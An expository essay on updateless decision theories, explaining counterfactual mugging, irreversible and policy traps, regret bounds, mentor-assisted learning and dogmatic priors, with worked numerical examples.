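# Updateless decision theories in one-shot environments with traps

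## What updateless agents, one-shot environments and traps are

Updateless decision theory is a family of rules for choosing actions. An agent that follows one of these rules acts on the plan that looked best before it had observed anything, carrying out the part that fits its situation. It never revises the probabilities it used to evaluate the plan. Wei Dai and other contributors to the online forum LessWrong developed the idea from 2009 onwards, mainly for problems in which somebody predicts what the agent would do and acts on the prediction.

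Updateless decision theory does well on the puzzles its inventors had in mind. It is much less clear how an updateless agent fares when it goes through its environment only once and can make irreversible mistakes.

### Priors, policies and updating

A *prior* is the set of probabilities an agent assigns to the ways the world might be before it observes anything. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Wei Dai, 2009) uses the example of an urn with five red balls and five white ones, drawn one at a time without replacement. If every order of drawing is equally likely, the prior probability that the first ball is red is 1/2. If the first ball is red, four of the nine remaining balls are red, so an observer who takes the draw into account assigns a probability of 4/9 to the next ball being red. After a second red ball, the probability for the third is 3/8. The observer is *updating*, which means ruling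 out the possibilities that the evidence excludes and rescaling the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to one.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action for every possible sequence of observations. In Dai's urn problem, the agent states a probability that the next ball is red, so a policy lists one probability for each possible sequence of colours, including those that never come up. *Utility* is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own standards, and the *expected utility* of a policy is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. All the agents discussed so far maximise expected utility, but an *updateful* agent weights outcomes by the revised probabilities, while an *updateless* agent keeps using the prior.

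An updateless agent still uses what it sees, as the urn example shows. Dai scored the agent by the logarithm of the probability it had given to the colour that came up. The policy with the best average score over all possible orders is to state the share of red among the balls still in the urn: 1/2 at the start, 4/9 after one red ball, 3/8 after two. An agent that picks its policy by the prior therefore gives the same probabilities as an updating agent. Its policy already contains an entry for "two reds so far", and the agent uses that entry when it has seen two reds.

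The agreement arises because what the agent states after two red balls does not affect runs that begin with a white one. Those runs add the same amount to every option's score, so they do not affect which option scores highest. Dai made the general point that the agent can safely ignore any world that never presents it with its current input and does not depend on its answer, without first setting that world's probability to zero.

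Updateful and updateless agents can choose differently when what an agent would do in one course of events changes what happens in another. This is called a *cross-branch effect*, and it usually arises from a predictor.

### Counterfactual mugging

The standard example comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). A being called Omega, honest and extremely good at predicting people, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $100, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $10 on tails. The agent knows all of this. Omega now appears, reports that the coin came up tails, and asks for the $10.

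Before the toss, paying has the higher expected value. A policy of paying on tails brings in $100 half the time and costs $10 the other half, for an expected gain of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45, while a policy of refusing brings in nothing. (Nesov's stakes were $100 and $10,000, which put the gain at $4,950.) After the toss, an agent that has updated on tails gives heads a probability of zero, so it compares losing $10 with losing nothing and refuses. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) points out that the two most popular decision theories, causal and evidential, both recommend refusing, because both have the agent evaluate its options after updating.

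Yet if the same agent had been asked early enough whether to commit to paying, it would have said yes. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry in the LessWrong wiki, treats this conflict between earlier and later preferences as the main motivation for the theory. An updateless agent avoids the conflict because it keeps assigning heads a probability of one half. It calculates that paying has an expected value of $45, so it pays.

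Nesov designed the problem to exclude easy solutions. The agent learns about the game only after the coin has landed, so it cannot sign a contract beforehand, and it will never meet Omega again, so it cannot be paying to build a reputation. In the world where the agent pays, it gets no benefit from doing so. Nesov asked readers whether paying under those conditions was an example of winning, and they have disagreed since.

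Omega makes the structure clear, but weaker predictors create the same structure. The wiki entry gives an example with ordinary people. Alice lets it be known that she will hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her. Once he has stolen, carrying out the threat only leaves her worse off. But if Bob can tell whether she would retaliate, and seldom steals from people who would, then a policy of retaliating is better for her overall. Bob's decision not to steal depends on what Alice would do if he stole, even though he may never do so.

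### UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1

Let O be a finite set of possible observations and A a finite set of possible actions. The agent runs for n steps, and at each step it receives an observation and then acts. A *history* h is the string of observations so far. A policy π assigns an action π(h) to every history shorter than n, and a utility function U assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every complete history of length n.

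The unusual ingredient is the environment. In a textbook decision problem, the next observation depends on the history and on the actions the agent has actually taken along the way. Here an environment e takes the current history *and the entire policy*, and returns a probability for each possible next observation. That is general enough to cover a predictor of any kind. In counterfactual mugging the first observation is "heads" or "tails", with probability one half each. After "heads", the environment gives probability one to the observation "$100 received" if π(tails) is to pay, and probability one to "nothing received" if it is to refuse. What follows heads depends on an action the agent takes only after tails. (To fit utilities between 0 and 1, one rescales the dollar amounts, which changes no choice.)

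A policy and an environment together fix a probability for every complete history, and so an expected utility. If the agent is unsure which environment it faces, its prior P gives each candidate a probability P(e), and the value of a policy is the average over the candidates:

V(π) = Σₑ P(e) · E[U | π, e]

Each candidate environment is a *hypothesis* in the prior. With all expectations below taken by the prior, three kinds of agent differ as follows:

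- An updateful agent, at history h, takes the action a that maximises E[U | h, π(h) = a].
- A UDT 1.0 agent, at history h, takes the action a that maximises E[U | π(h) = a].
- A UDT 1.1 agent finds the policy π* that maximises V(π), and at history h takes the action π*(h).

Deleting h from the condition turns the updateful rule into UDT 1.0. In the mugging, the updateful agent conditions on tails, so it compares −$10 with $0, while the UDT 1.0 agent does not condition on tails and compares $45 with $0.

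UDT 1.0 chooses the action for one history at a time, so the agent has to guess what it would do at every other history. If that guess is bad, the agent can choose an action that is best only under the guess. UDT 1.1 compares whole policies, so it also finds improvements that require changing the actions at several histories together.

Demski and colleagues illustrate the gap with two buttons. An experimenter asks the agent to press red or green, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is now the second round, and asks again. Two greens earn $10, two reds earn $5, and a mixed pair earns nothing. Suppose that in the second round the agent assigns probability q to having pressed red in the first, and treats q as independent of its current choice. The expected payoff is then 5q dollars for red and 10(1 − q) dollars for green, so a UDT 1.0 agent presses red whenever q is above two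 thirds. A UDT 1.1 agent compares the four policies directly and presses green twice. This problem arises only because the agent can tell the rounds apart. If they looked identical, a single entry in the policy would determine both presses, and UDT 1.0 would also choose green.

Dai proposed both versions. UDT 1.0 goes back to *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which he published on 13 August 2009, about five months after Nesov's puzzle. *Timeline of decision theory* notes that the post did not yet contain the name "updateless". He proposed UDT 1.1 in a second post on 19 February 2010, after finding a case where choosing each action separately did not produce the best overall plan. His formulation represents possible worlds as computer programs that call the agent as a subroutine, rather than as a tree of histories. The agent uses what Dai called a "mathematical intuition" to estimate how those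 programs would run if it gave a particular output. Tyrrell McAllister formalized this in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*. In UDT 1.0, the intuition takes an input and a single output and returns probabilities for the ways the programs might run. In UDT 1.1, it takes a complete mapping from inputs to outputs instead. Neither Dai nor McAllister specified how the intuition works, and Dai listed reasoning under mathematical uncertainty as an open problem.

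### One-shot environments

A *one-shot environment* is one that the agent goes through once, following a single path through the tree of histories, with no resets and no repeated trials of the same problem. The agent may still make many decisions, since the run may last for millions of steps, and it may learn a good deal on the way.

Much of machine learning theory assumes a more forgiving setting than a one-shot environment with traps. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, contrasts one-shot learning with "episodic" learning, which divides time into episodes. In some versions, the world returns to its starting state after each episode. In others it does not, but the agent is judged only on how well it does from the state it has reached, so earlier damage is not counted against it. Either way, ruining an episode is treated as an acceptable way to gain information. Kosoy gives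 controlling a spaceship and performing surgery as examples of tasks where this is unacceptable, at least when no simulation is accurate enough to practise in.

An updateless agent with only one run also has little chance to check its policy against results. If Omega came back a hundred times and tossed a new coin each time, an agent that always paid would expect to receive $100 about fifty times and lose $10 about fifty times, and could see from its bank balance that paying was profitable. With one toss, an agent that sees tails gets no such confirmation. Its case for paying rests entirely on the prior, and if the prior was wrong about Omega, the agent has no later trials in which to recover the loss.

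### Two kinds of trap

Writers on this subject use the word "trap" for two quite different dangers.

An *irreversible trap* is an action that permanently puts a large part of the attainable value out of reach. For example, a hungry walker finds two kinds of mushroom, one nourishing and one deadly, and has no way to tell them apart except by eating one and risking death. The danger comes from the environment, so it threatens updateful and updateless agents alike. Kosoy uses "trap" in this sense, for a state that, once entered, makes the agent's *regret* (its shortfall against the best policy for that environment) grow in proportion to time.

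A *policy trap* is a hypothesis in the agent's prior under which one exact policy earns a reward and any deviation brings punishment, even a deviation in situations that arise only if the hypothesis is false. Suppose a young man gives some credence to a family story about a rich aunt who was an unfailing judge of character. In the story, she left him a fortune on condition that he was the sort of person who would wear a tie every day of his life, even if he knew there was no fortune. Then a lawyer shows him that the aunt died penniless. He takes off the tie if he updates, but if he is updateless, he wears it until he dies, provided the fortune was large enough to justify this under his original beliefs. He still gives the world where the money exists its original weight, and in that world the aunt's decision depended on what he would do in the world where it doesn't.

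He reasons the same way as the agent who pays Omega, but with a far-fetched story in place of the fair coin and a daily cost in place of a single payment. Policy traps are awkward for the theory because they exploit the feature that lets an updateless agent collect the $45.

The two dangers also need different remedies. Caution helps the walker, who can leave the mushrooms alone, but it doesn't help the man with the tie, because the hypothesis that keeps him in the tie also makes wearing it the cautious choice.

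The two meanings of "trap" cause confusion, sometimes within a single text. In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Abram Demski (2024) writes of "god" traps when discussing hypotheses that an updateless agent should keep out of its prior, and then, in a footnote, of "deadly traps" that make it irrational to explore an unknown environment. Kosoy, commenting on the essay, defines traps as "irreversible transitions" and calls the problem they pose "somewhat similar" to the updateless agent's difficulty with learning. The problems are similar because an agent that is careful about irreversible actions relies on its prior and gives up some chances to learn, and an updateless agent relies on its prior throughout. But the updateless agent's difficulty would remain even if no action were irreversible.

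### The question and four answers to it

In the puzzles, the agent is given its prior. It knows that the coin is fair and that Omega is honest. Demski points out this convention and asks how an agent could have acquired a prior so well matched to its situation. An agent that has to learn what kind of world it lives in needs to start with a broad prior, which gives some probability to many strange hypotheses, including the aunt's will. The agent then has one run in which to act on that prior. Can an updateless agent do well under these conditions without modification?

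One answer is that a good prior is enough. A reader suggested in reply to Demski that a reasonable prior would give the troublesome hypotheses a low probability to begin with. Another answer is that updateless theories work only in environments where the agent's choice in one situation has a limited influence on what happens in others. Demski answers that the agent must be able to revise its prior in some respects as it works out which prior it should have had. Kosoy would have the agent keep its prior about the physical world and learn from experience only about logic, meaning the results of reasoning and computation.

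## Why no agent can be guaranteed to do well when mistakes are irreversible

An agent that gets only one run through an unknown environment would benefit from a guarantee that, whatever the environment is, the agent will do nearly as well as if it had known the environment from the start. Learning theory provides such guarantees for many kinds of environment. But a short proof shows that irreversible traps rule them out in general for every agent, updateless or not.

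### Regret and learnable classes

The regret of a policy π in an environment e is

Reg(π, e) = max over π′ of E[U | π′, e] − E[U | π, e].

Suppose each step gives a reward between 0 and 1, and let the utility of a run of n steps be its average reward. Regret then also lies between 0 and 1, however long the run is.

Some regret is unavoidable, because the agent has to spend time finding out where it is. What matters is whether the regret fades as the run gets longer. A class of environments is *learnable* if there is a family of policies π₁, π₂, π₃, …, one for each length of run, such that for every environment e in the class

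Reg(πₙ, e) → 0 as n → ∞.

The same family has to work for every member of the class, since the agent doesn't know which one it is in. The essay *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives the corresponding definition for endless runs, where a discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, and γ approaching 1 takes the place of n going to infinity.

In an easy case, an agent chooses between two slot machines, one that pays a dollar 60% of the time and one that pays a dollar 40% of the time, without knowing which is which. If it tries each machine a thousand times, it will almost certainly learn which is better, and its tries on the worse one will cost it an expected $200. Spread over a million pulls, that is a fiftieth of a cent per pull. *Performance guarantees* extends this result to much richer environments with finitely many states, as long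 as the agent can always get from any state to any other.

### Two environments that no agent can learn

Suppose the agent must press one of two buttons, A or B, on the first step. In environment X, pressing A gives a reward of 1 on every step, and pressing B gives 0 on every step, whatever the agent does afterwards. In environment Y, the buttons are swapped. The two outcomes are usually called Heaven and Hell.

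Before the first press, the agent has seen nothing that differs between X and Y, so it presses A with the same probability p in both. The best policy for each environment gets utility 1. The agent's expected utility is p in X and 1 − p in Y, so its regret is 1 − p in X and p in Y. These regrets add up to 1, so the larger is at least 1/2, however long the run is. The class {X, Y} is therefore not learnable. Tossing a coin gives a regret of exactly 1/2 in each environment, and no policy has a better worst case.

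Starting in a good state doesn't help either. In the version Kosoy uses, the agent starts in one and stays there as long as it keeps taking one of its two actions. The other action permanently ruins its prospects, and the agent doesn't know which action is which. More intelligence or computing power wouldn't help, because the agent has no information about which action is safe.

The problem comes from having both environments in the class. X alone is learnable, because the agent can simply press A. The pair would also be learnable if the agent could first spend one step, without reward, reading a label that showed which button was which. Its regret would then be 1/n in both environments. So a class that contains traps can still be learnable if the agent has a safe way to find out about them in time.

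Kosoy has pointed out that an agent's regret can disappear even though its risk of Hell stays the same. Suppose there is only one environment, and a fair coin inside it decides which button leads to Heaven. The best policy for that environment has an expected value of only 1/2, so an agent that presses either button has no regret. Whether the agent has fallen short therefore depends on whether we treat the uncertainty as the agent's ignorance or as chance in the world.

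### What resets change

Suppose instead that the run consists of k equal episodes, each starting with the agent in front of the same two buttons. The agent presses A in the first episode. If that leads to Hell, it presses B in all the others. It loses at most one episode out of k, so its regret is at most 1/k, which goes to zero as k grows. In the one-shot version, the agent learns just as much from the first press, but it can't use the information because it doesn't get to choose again.

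Some theorists don't assume resets and instead ignore earlier damage when evaluating an agent. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, observe that an agent in Hell counts as successful by this measure, because all its remaining actions are equally good. According to Kosoy, algorithms designed to score well by this measure in sufficiently general classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep exploring at random.

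### Asymptotically optimal agents and their fate

An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable environment, the value of its policy from its current position approaches the best value attainable from that position, with probability 1. An environment is computable if a program can calculate its probabilities to any desired accuracy. Value here is expected discounted future reward, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement than vanishing regret because it compares the agent only with what is still attainable, whatever has already happened. The two buttons don't rule it out, and agents that satisfy it exist.

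*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that asymptotically optimal agents eventually get destroyed or incapacitated. The theorem assumes "No Heaven", which means that in the true environment no course of action makes the agent's value approach 1, the maximum. Under that assumption, for any event, with probability 1 the event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is accessible if the agent keeps returning to some recognisable kind of situation in which a fixed procedure, lasting a fixed number of steps, would bring the event about with at least some fixed probability ε. When the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is either destroyed or incapacitated, in the sense that its destruction becomes inaccessible.

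The first step of the argument is to show that an asymptotically optimal agent must try everything. Suppose the agent could carry out some computable procedure in a situation that keeps recurring, but does so only nine times. Consider a second environment that is identical to the true one until the tenth attempt, after which every reward is maximal forever. Since the agent never makes a tenth attempt, its experience is the same in both environments. In the second environment, it always remains one attempt away from a value of 1, but by the No Heaven assumption, the value it obtains does not approach 1. Its value therefore does not converge to the best available there, and because the second environment is computable, the agent is not asymptotically optimal. The same reasoning applies to any finite number of attempts, so an asymptotically optimal agent must carry out the procedure infinitely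 often.

One such procedure destroys the agent with probability at least ε, as long as destruction stays accessible. The chance of surviving m separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)^m, which goes to zero as m grows. If ε is 1%, that chance is at most 37% for a hundred attempts and about 1 in 23,000 for a thousand.

Cohen and colleagues call an agent "incapacitated" if it can no longer reach its own destruction. They concede that the word doesn't suit a chess program, which never had that ability. It suits a person better, because a person would have to lose a great deal of freedom before self-destruction became impossible. But the definition would also cover an agent whose surroundings someone had made perfectly safe, so the theorem is bleak only where the danger is permanent.

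The result also depends on demanding success in *every* computable environment. The paper describes how one of its writers wondered as a child whether jumping from high enough would let them fly. The child thought it unlikely and never tried it, but was bothered by the thought of perhaps missing out on something enormous. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to test such an idea.

### Assuming that there are no traps

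The easiest way to avoid this problem is to study only environments from which the agent can always recover. Most of the theory assumes this, which may be close enough to the truth for slot machines or a robot that practises in a simulator. Plaut and colleagues object that a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash, however well it drives afterwards.

It is less obvious whether the world is forgiving. In a 2018 online discussion of his research programme, Kosoy suggested that humanity has avoided disaster partly because its environment is favourable. A single person or small group can seldom ruin everybody, so human history is roughly like learning in episodes, with each life as an episode. Jessica Taylor, another researcher, replied that people avoid some traps by thinking ahead. Taylor's examples were the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer and the policy of nuclear deterrence, which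 nobody could responsibly have tested by trial and error. Kosoy answered that learning in the relevant sense includes thinking, and that we need to explain why we tend to acquire the knowledge before we reach the trap. Neither of them thought the world was free of traps.

### Taking advice from a mentor

If the agent cannot safely find out which button is which, somebody who knows can press the right one. Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning turns this idea into a theorem about one-shot environments. In each round the agent either acts or hands the move to an advisor and watches what the advisor does. In every state, the advisor must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and must take an optimal action with a probability above some fixed minimum. It need not be good at the task. For instance, if no slot machine is a trap, an advisor that picks machines at random qualifies.

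The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor's habits. Occasionally it draws one at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for it. Before each move, it checks that the advisor would sometimes make the same move under every hypothesis the agent still considers plausible. If so, the move is safe, because the advisor never makes unsafe ones. Otherwise the agent delegates the move to the advisor. When the time horizon becomes 10,000 times as long, the bound on average regret falls to a tenth of its previous value, while the bound on the number of delegations rises only tenfold.

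With two buttons, the agent would let the advisor make the first press and so reach Heaven. But the proof covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions, and the agent must know its time horizon in advance. The advisor must also stay reliable in any state the agent brings about. One reader of Kosoy's programme doubted this last condition, because an AI system might start building a nuclear reactor, and an advisor who did not understand reactors could hardly be trusted to take over halfway. Kosoy proposed that both parties keep a diary of their reasoning, so that the AI would build only what it had first explained, but had no formal analysis of the idea.

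Kosoy also found a case outside the finite setting where a reasonable advisor does not help. The agent can take actions *a* and *b* as often as it likes, and then *c*, which ends the preparation. It then receives rewards for as long as the preparation lasted. In one environment, the reward rate equals the share of *a* among the actions it took during the preparation, and in a second environment it equals the share of *b*. A single wrong choice between *a* and *b* lowers the reward rate very little, so an advisor can toss a coin each time without doing anything reckless. An advisor that does this behaves identically in both environments. The agent cannot tell the environments apart until it has taken *c*, when the shares can no longer change, and the two-button argument applies to the shares as it did to p.

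Cohen and colleagues built an agent called Mentee that does not need a finite list of states. It assigns probabilities to all computable environments and to the mentor's possible policies, and defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more by doing so. Because its prior leaves only a finite amount of information to gain, its probability of deferring goes to zero. In the long run, it does at least as well from whatever situation it is in as the mentor would from there. This measure again ignores losses from earlier mistakes, and Mentee can still fall into a trap when it acts on its own beliefs. They tested it on a ten-by-ten grid with scattered rewards, and traps that took away 30 points on every step thereafter. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than the mentor and better than three asymptotically optimal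 agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred on about 7% of its steps.

More recent work looks for guarantees that do count past mistakes, without a finite set of states. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, treat the agent's payoff on each step as its chance of avoiding catastrophe on that step, so the product of the payoffs is its chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run. They assume that the agent can apply a mentor's advice about one situation to a similar one, with an error at most proportional to the distance between the two. A doctor's advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, for example, should be nearly right for a 3.1 mm spot. Even so, they proved that if the agent asks for help on a vanishing share of steps, in some cases it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly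 have avoided. But if the mentor's policy comes from a class simple enough to learn in the ordinary, catastrophe-free setting, the total shortfall against the mentor and the rate of asking can both go to zero.

In 2025 Plaut and colleagues extended the positive result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward, in environments with infinitely many states, irreversible changes and no resets. The agent and mentor are compared from the same starting state, so the comparison includes all the reward the agent loses by falling into a trap. But the standard is the mentor's performance, which is low if the mentor is mediocre, whereas Kosoy's agent approaches optimal performance even with a mediocre advisor. The bounds also weaken quickly when it takes many numbers to describe a situation. With n numbers, the bound on questions over T steps grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants, the bound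 for a million steps is about 32,000 questions if n is 1, and about 530,000 if n is 10.

All these results rely on knowledge of the traps from outside the agent. Kosoy has acknowledged this, comparing the advisor to a parent who keeps a child out of danger while it explores. Parents learned from their own parents, and evolution may have supplied some of the knowledge, but the chain of advisors has to start somewhere, and humanity as a whole has had none. An agent without outside help needs to be judged by a different standard.

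### Settling for Bayes-optimality

A Bayes-optimal policy has the highest expected utility under a given prior, or equivalently the lowest average regret when each environment is weighted by its prior probability. Such a policy exists whether or not there are traps. If the agent gives X a probability of 0.9 and Y a probability of 0.1, it presses A. Its average regret is 0.1, but its regret is 0 in X and 1 in Y, so a Bayes-optimal policy can still do badly in the environment the agent is actually in.

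Without traps, the distinction between being Bayes-optimal and learning the class of environments matters little. *Performance guarantees* proves that if a countable class is learnable and the prior gives every member nonzero probability, then the Bayes-optimal policies learn the class. With traps, a policy can be Bayes-optimal without learning the class, and a Bayes-optimal agent may reasonably decide to stop exploring.

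Cohen and colleagues give an example in which action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives 0 before some unknown date and 1 from then on, but the agent assigns probability 1/2 to the date never coming. The agent discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. At the start, trying action 1 once is worth at least 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the date will never come rises to 102/103. Trying again is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent takes action 0 forever. This choice is optimal given the agent's beliefs, even though it may be missing out on a reward of 1 per step.

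Bayes-optimal policies can be infeasible to compute. Arumugam and Singh's *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction* describes exact solutions to Bayesian reinforcement-learning problems as intractable, and notes that much of the literature therefore looks for approximations. Some approximations work well when there are no traps. For example, posterior sampling, which draws a hypothesis at random and acts on it for a while, approaches Bayes-optimality in a reasonable time when the hypotheses are few and small. It fails when there are traps, because an agent that keeps acting on randomly drawn hypotheses will sooner or later draw one under which entering the trap looks best.

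Kosoy posed the open problem of whether any efficient algorithm could do the same when traps are allowed. The answer is no, and Kosoy accepts that this more or less settles the matter. The problem is NP-hard even when the environments are deterministic, so no algorithm can solve it in polynomial time unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe. Approximating the solution is also hard, at least to within an error on the order of one divided by the number of hypotheses.

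That leaves room for rougher approximations and for special cases. Kosoy has sketched a special case in which the agent starts with some actions it knows are safe, explores using only those, and uses what it learns to certify more. One can efficiently compute whether this process will uncover enough safe actions to find an optimal policy, whereas deciding whether an arbitrary prior is learnable is NP-hard. Kosoy has also proposed a metacognitive agent, which treats the computation as something to learn about.

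### Low regret or a good prior?

In 2018, Taylor and Kosoy discussed which standard should define intelligence. Kosoy wanted a bound on regret, and asked what assumption could rule out X or Y, since they cannot both belong to a learnable class. Taylor saw no reason to rule out either. Taylor thought the sensible response to the two buttons was to give up on learning every environment and maximise expected utility under a fixed prior.

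Kosoy had two objections. The first was computational, and the hardness result has since confirmed it. The second was that an agent that does well only on average over imagined worlds might do badly in the actual one, and any success there would be a coincidence. In Kosoy's example of "Bayesian paranoia", an agent whose prior makes it plausible that raising its left arm will send it to Hell never raises the arm, and so never learns that doing so is harmless. Early experimenters with electricity could not have shown that their work was harmless either, but it was good that they went ahead.

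Taylor replied that this need not be a coincidence, because evolution selects the priors that work from among many. Taylor did agree that we need to explain why any simple prior works well in our universe at all. But when Kosoy suggested building general optimism into the prior, Taylor called it a hack, because the agent should expect good fortune in the specific ways that its knowledge of the world supports.

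Taylor had the stronger position on the narrower question of what to require of an agent that may meet traps. No agent can satisfy a regret bound on {X, Y}, and Kosoy later wrote that approximating Bayes-optimality is the only obvious natural requirement when the prior is unlearnable. Kosoy's worry about paranoia still applies, because Bayes-optimality is only as good as the prior, and requiring it doesn't determine which prior the agent should have.

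### Updating makes no difference to the two buttons

Suppose an agent gives X a prior probability of q. An updateful agent has nothing to update on before the first press, so it still gives X a probability of q. It expects a reward of q from A and 1 − q from B, so it presses A if q is more than 1/2. A UDT 1.0 agent compares the same two numbers. A UDT 1.1 agent compares whole policies, but nothing after the first press affects the reward, so it too compares q with 1 − q. All three agents press the same button, and if it is the wrong one, each has a regret of 1.

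Updateful and updateless agents still agree when there is something to update on. Let q be 1/2, so that X and Y are equally likely, and let a light come on before the press, green with probability 0.8 in X and 0.2 in Y, and otherwise red. An updateful agent that sees green raises its probability for X to 0.8 and presses A. An updateless agent keeps X at 1/2 and compares how much each possible entry for green adds to the value of its policy. "Press A on green" adds 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and "press B on green" adds 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so it also presses A. By symmetry, both agents press B on red, and each ends up in Hell with probability 0.2. They could choose differently only if what an agent does in one branch affected its outcome in another, and policy traps exploit this kind of effect.

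## How one hypothesis in the prior can bind an updateless agent permanently

In a policy trap, one reward depends on what the agent would do in every situation it could meet, including situations that prove the trap isn't real.

Diffractor (2024) pointed out in *UDT1.01* that one can build such a trap around any policy, however arbitrary. This is possible because an environment in the formal setting responds to the whole policy, including the entries that the agent will never use.

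### Obeying in the wrong world

Suppose an agent's prior includes a trap, a false hypothesis under which a policy scores well only if it prescribes obedience at every history, even those that could never occur if the hypothesis were true. An updateful agent drops the hypothesis once the evidence rules it out, but an updateless agent still counts it at its prior weight. Under that hypothesis, a single act of disobedience would forfeit the whole reward, so the updateless agent obeys whatever evidence arrives.

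The trap can win this calculation even if the agent always thought it very unlikely. Let utilities run from 0 to 1. The true world has a prior weight of 10⁻⁶ and gives 1 for disobeying and 0.2 for obeying. The trap has a weight of 10⁻⁵ and gives 1 for complete obedience and 0 for anything less. Every other hypothesis gives the same utility either way, so it drops out of the comparison, which leaves:

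- Obey: 10⁻⁶ × 0.2 + 10⁻⁵ × 1 = 1.02 × 10⁻⁵
- Disobey: 10⁻⁶ × 1 + 10⁻⁵ × 0 = 10⁻⁶

Obeying scores about ten times as high, so a UDT 1.1 agent obeys. Disobeying only some of the time would be worse than always disobeying, because it still forfeits the trap's reward and earns less in the true world. The agent gets 0.2 when it could have had 1, so its regret is 0.8, and a longer run does not reduce it.

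The weights in the example are not unusual. An agent that considers a million worlds equally likely gives each of them, including the true one, a probability of 10⁻⁶. The agent gave the trap only one chance in 100,000, but the trap still determines its policy because the true world had an even lower prior.

An updateful agent whose evidence rules out the trap expects 1 from disobeying and 0.2 from obeying, so it disobeys. Inconclusive evidence can also be enough. The agent obeys only while the trap's weight is more than 0.8 times that of the true world. The ratio starts at ten, so observations that are sixteen times as likely in the true world as under the trap reduce it to 0.625, and the agent disobeys. Four coin tosses would be enough if the agent could predict them with certainty in the true world but only guess at them under the trap.

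The updateless agent would also avoid being bound if the punishment depended only on its actions in the punishing world. It could then plan to obey at the histories that occur there and disobey at the histories that occur only in the true world. That plan scores 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻⁶ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, which is more than it would get by obeying everywhere. A policy trap blocks this plan by making the reward depend on both sets of histories. Diffractor devised influence measures to quantify this kind of dependence.

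### Why UDT 1.0 is easier to trap

A UDT 1.1 agent escapes a trap whose prior weight is small compared with the true world's, but a UDT 1.0 agent may not, because it evaluates one action at a time.

Suppose the prior gives the true world a weight of 0.999 and the trap a weight of 0.001. The agent makes ten observations, each with two possible values, which put it in one of 1,024 equally likely situations, and then it obeys or disobeys. The payoffs are as before, except that under the trap the agent gets 1 only if it would obey in all 1,024 situations. Obeying everywhere scores 0.999 × 0.2 + 0.001 = 0.2008, and disobeying everywhere scores 0.999. A UDT 1.1 agent compares these two policies and disobeys.

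A UDT 1.0 agent chooses an action only for the situation it is in. Suppose it expects that it would obey in the other 1,023. Disobeying in this one gains 0.8 in the true world, but the prior probability of being in this situation was 1 in 1,024, so the expected gain is 0.999 × 0.8 / 1,024, or about 0.00078. The expected loss is 0.001, the trap's entire contribution. The agent therefore obeys, and it would reason the same way in each of the other situations, so its expectation was correct. Because it never considers changing two actions together, it misses that disobeying in two situations would be better than always obeying, since the gain would double to about 0.00156 while the loss stayed at 0.001.

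*UDT1.01* compares the agent's counterparts in different situations to players in a very large game who all want the same thing. Such players can get stuck at a Nash equilibrium, where no player gains by changing only their own move, even though everybody would gain if several changed together.

The agent may not get stuck. If it expects to disobey in even one other situation, the trap's reward is already lost, so it loses nothing by disobeying here. It would also escape if it thought its choices in all situations had to match, because it would then be comparing 0.2008 with 0.999. Dai originally assumed that such links between choices would make choosing the best action equivalent to choosing the best policy.

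The problem grows with the number of observations. After twenty, there are more than a million possible situations, and disobeying in just one adds less than a millionth to expected utility. A trap then needs a prior weight of only about one in 1.3 million to keep a UDT 1.0 agent obeying, if the agent expects to obey in the other situations. An updateful agent doesn't divide its gain by the number of situations it might have been in. Even if its evidence leaves the trap with a probability of 0.001, it compares an expected utility of 0.999 for disobeying with 0.2008 for obeying, and disobeys.

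### Updateful agents and dogmatic priors

Updateful agents can also fall for threats they have no reason to believe. Someone who is sure that God will punish them after death for eating apples may never eat one, and nothing they experience in life has to count against the belief.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved a result of this kind about AIXI, an idealised updateful agent that gives some prior probability to every computable environment. For any computable policy π, there is a prior, which they called the dogmatic prior, under which AIXI follows π for as long as π's expected reward exceeds some small ε.

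The construction starts with any prior of the usual broad kind and adds one environment. As long as the agent follows a policy π, this environment produces observations with exactly the probabilities that the original prior gives them. After the first deviation, the agent is in Hell, where the reward is 0 forever. The new environment gets most of the weight, and the original prior gets ε times as much. Because the two make identical predictions while the agent obeys, its observations never change their relative weights. If ε is 0.01, the agent remains about 99% confident that deviating leads to Hell. Deviating is then worth at most about 0.0099, so the agent obeys whenever it expects more than 0.01 from obeying.

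*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a paper on learning among many agents, still gives the dogmatic prior as a notable example of how a badly chosen prior can keep AIXI from ever acting optimally.

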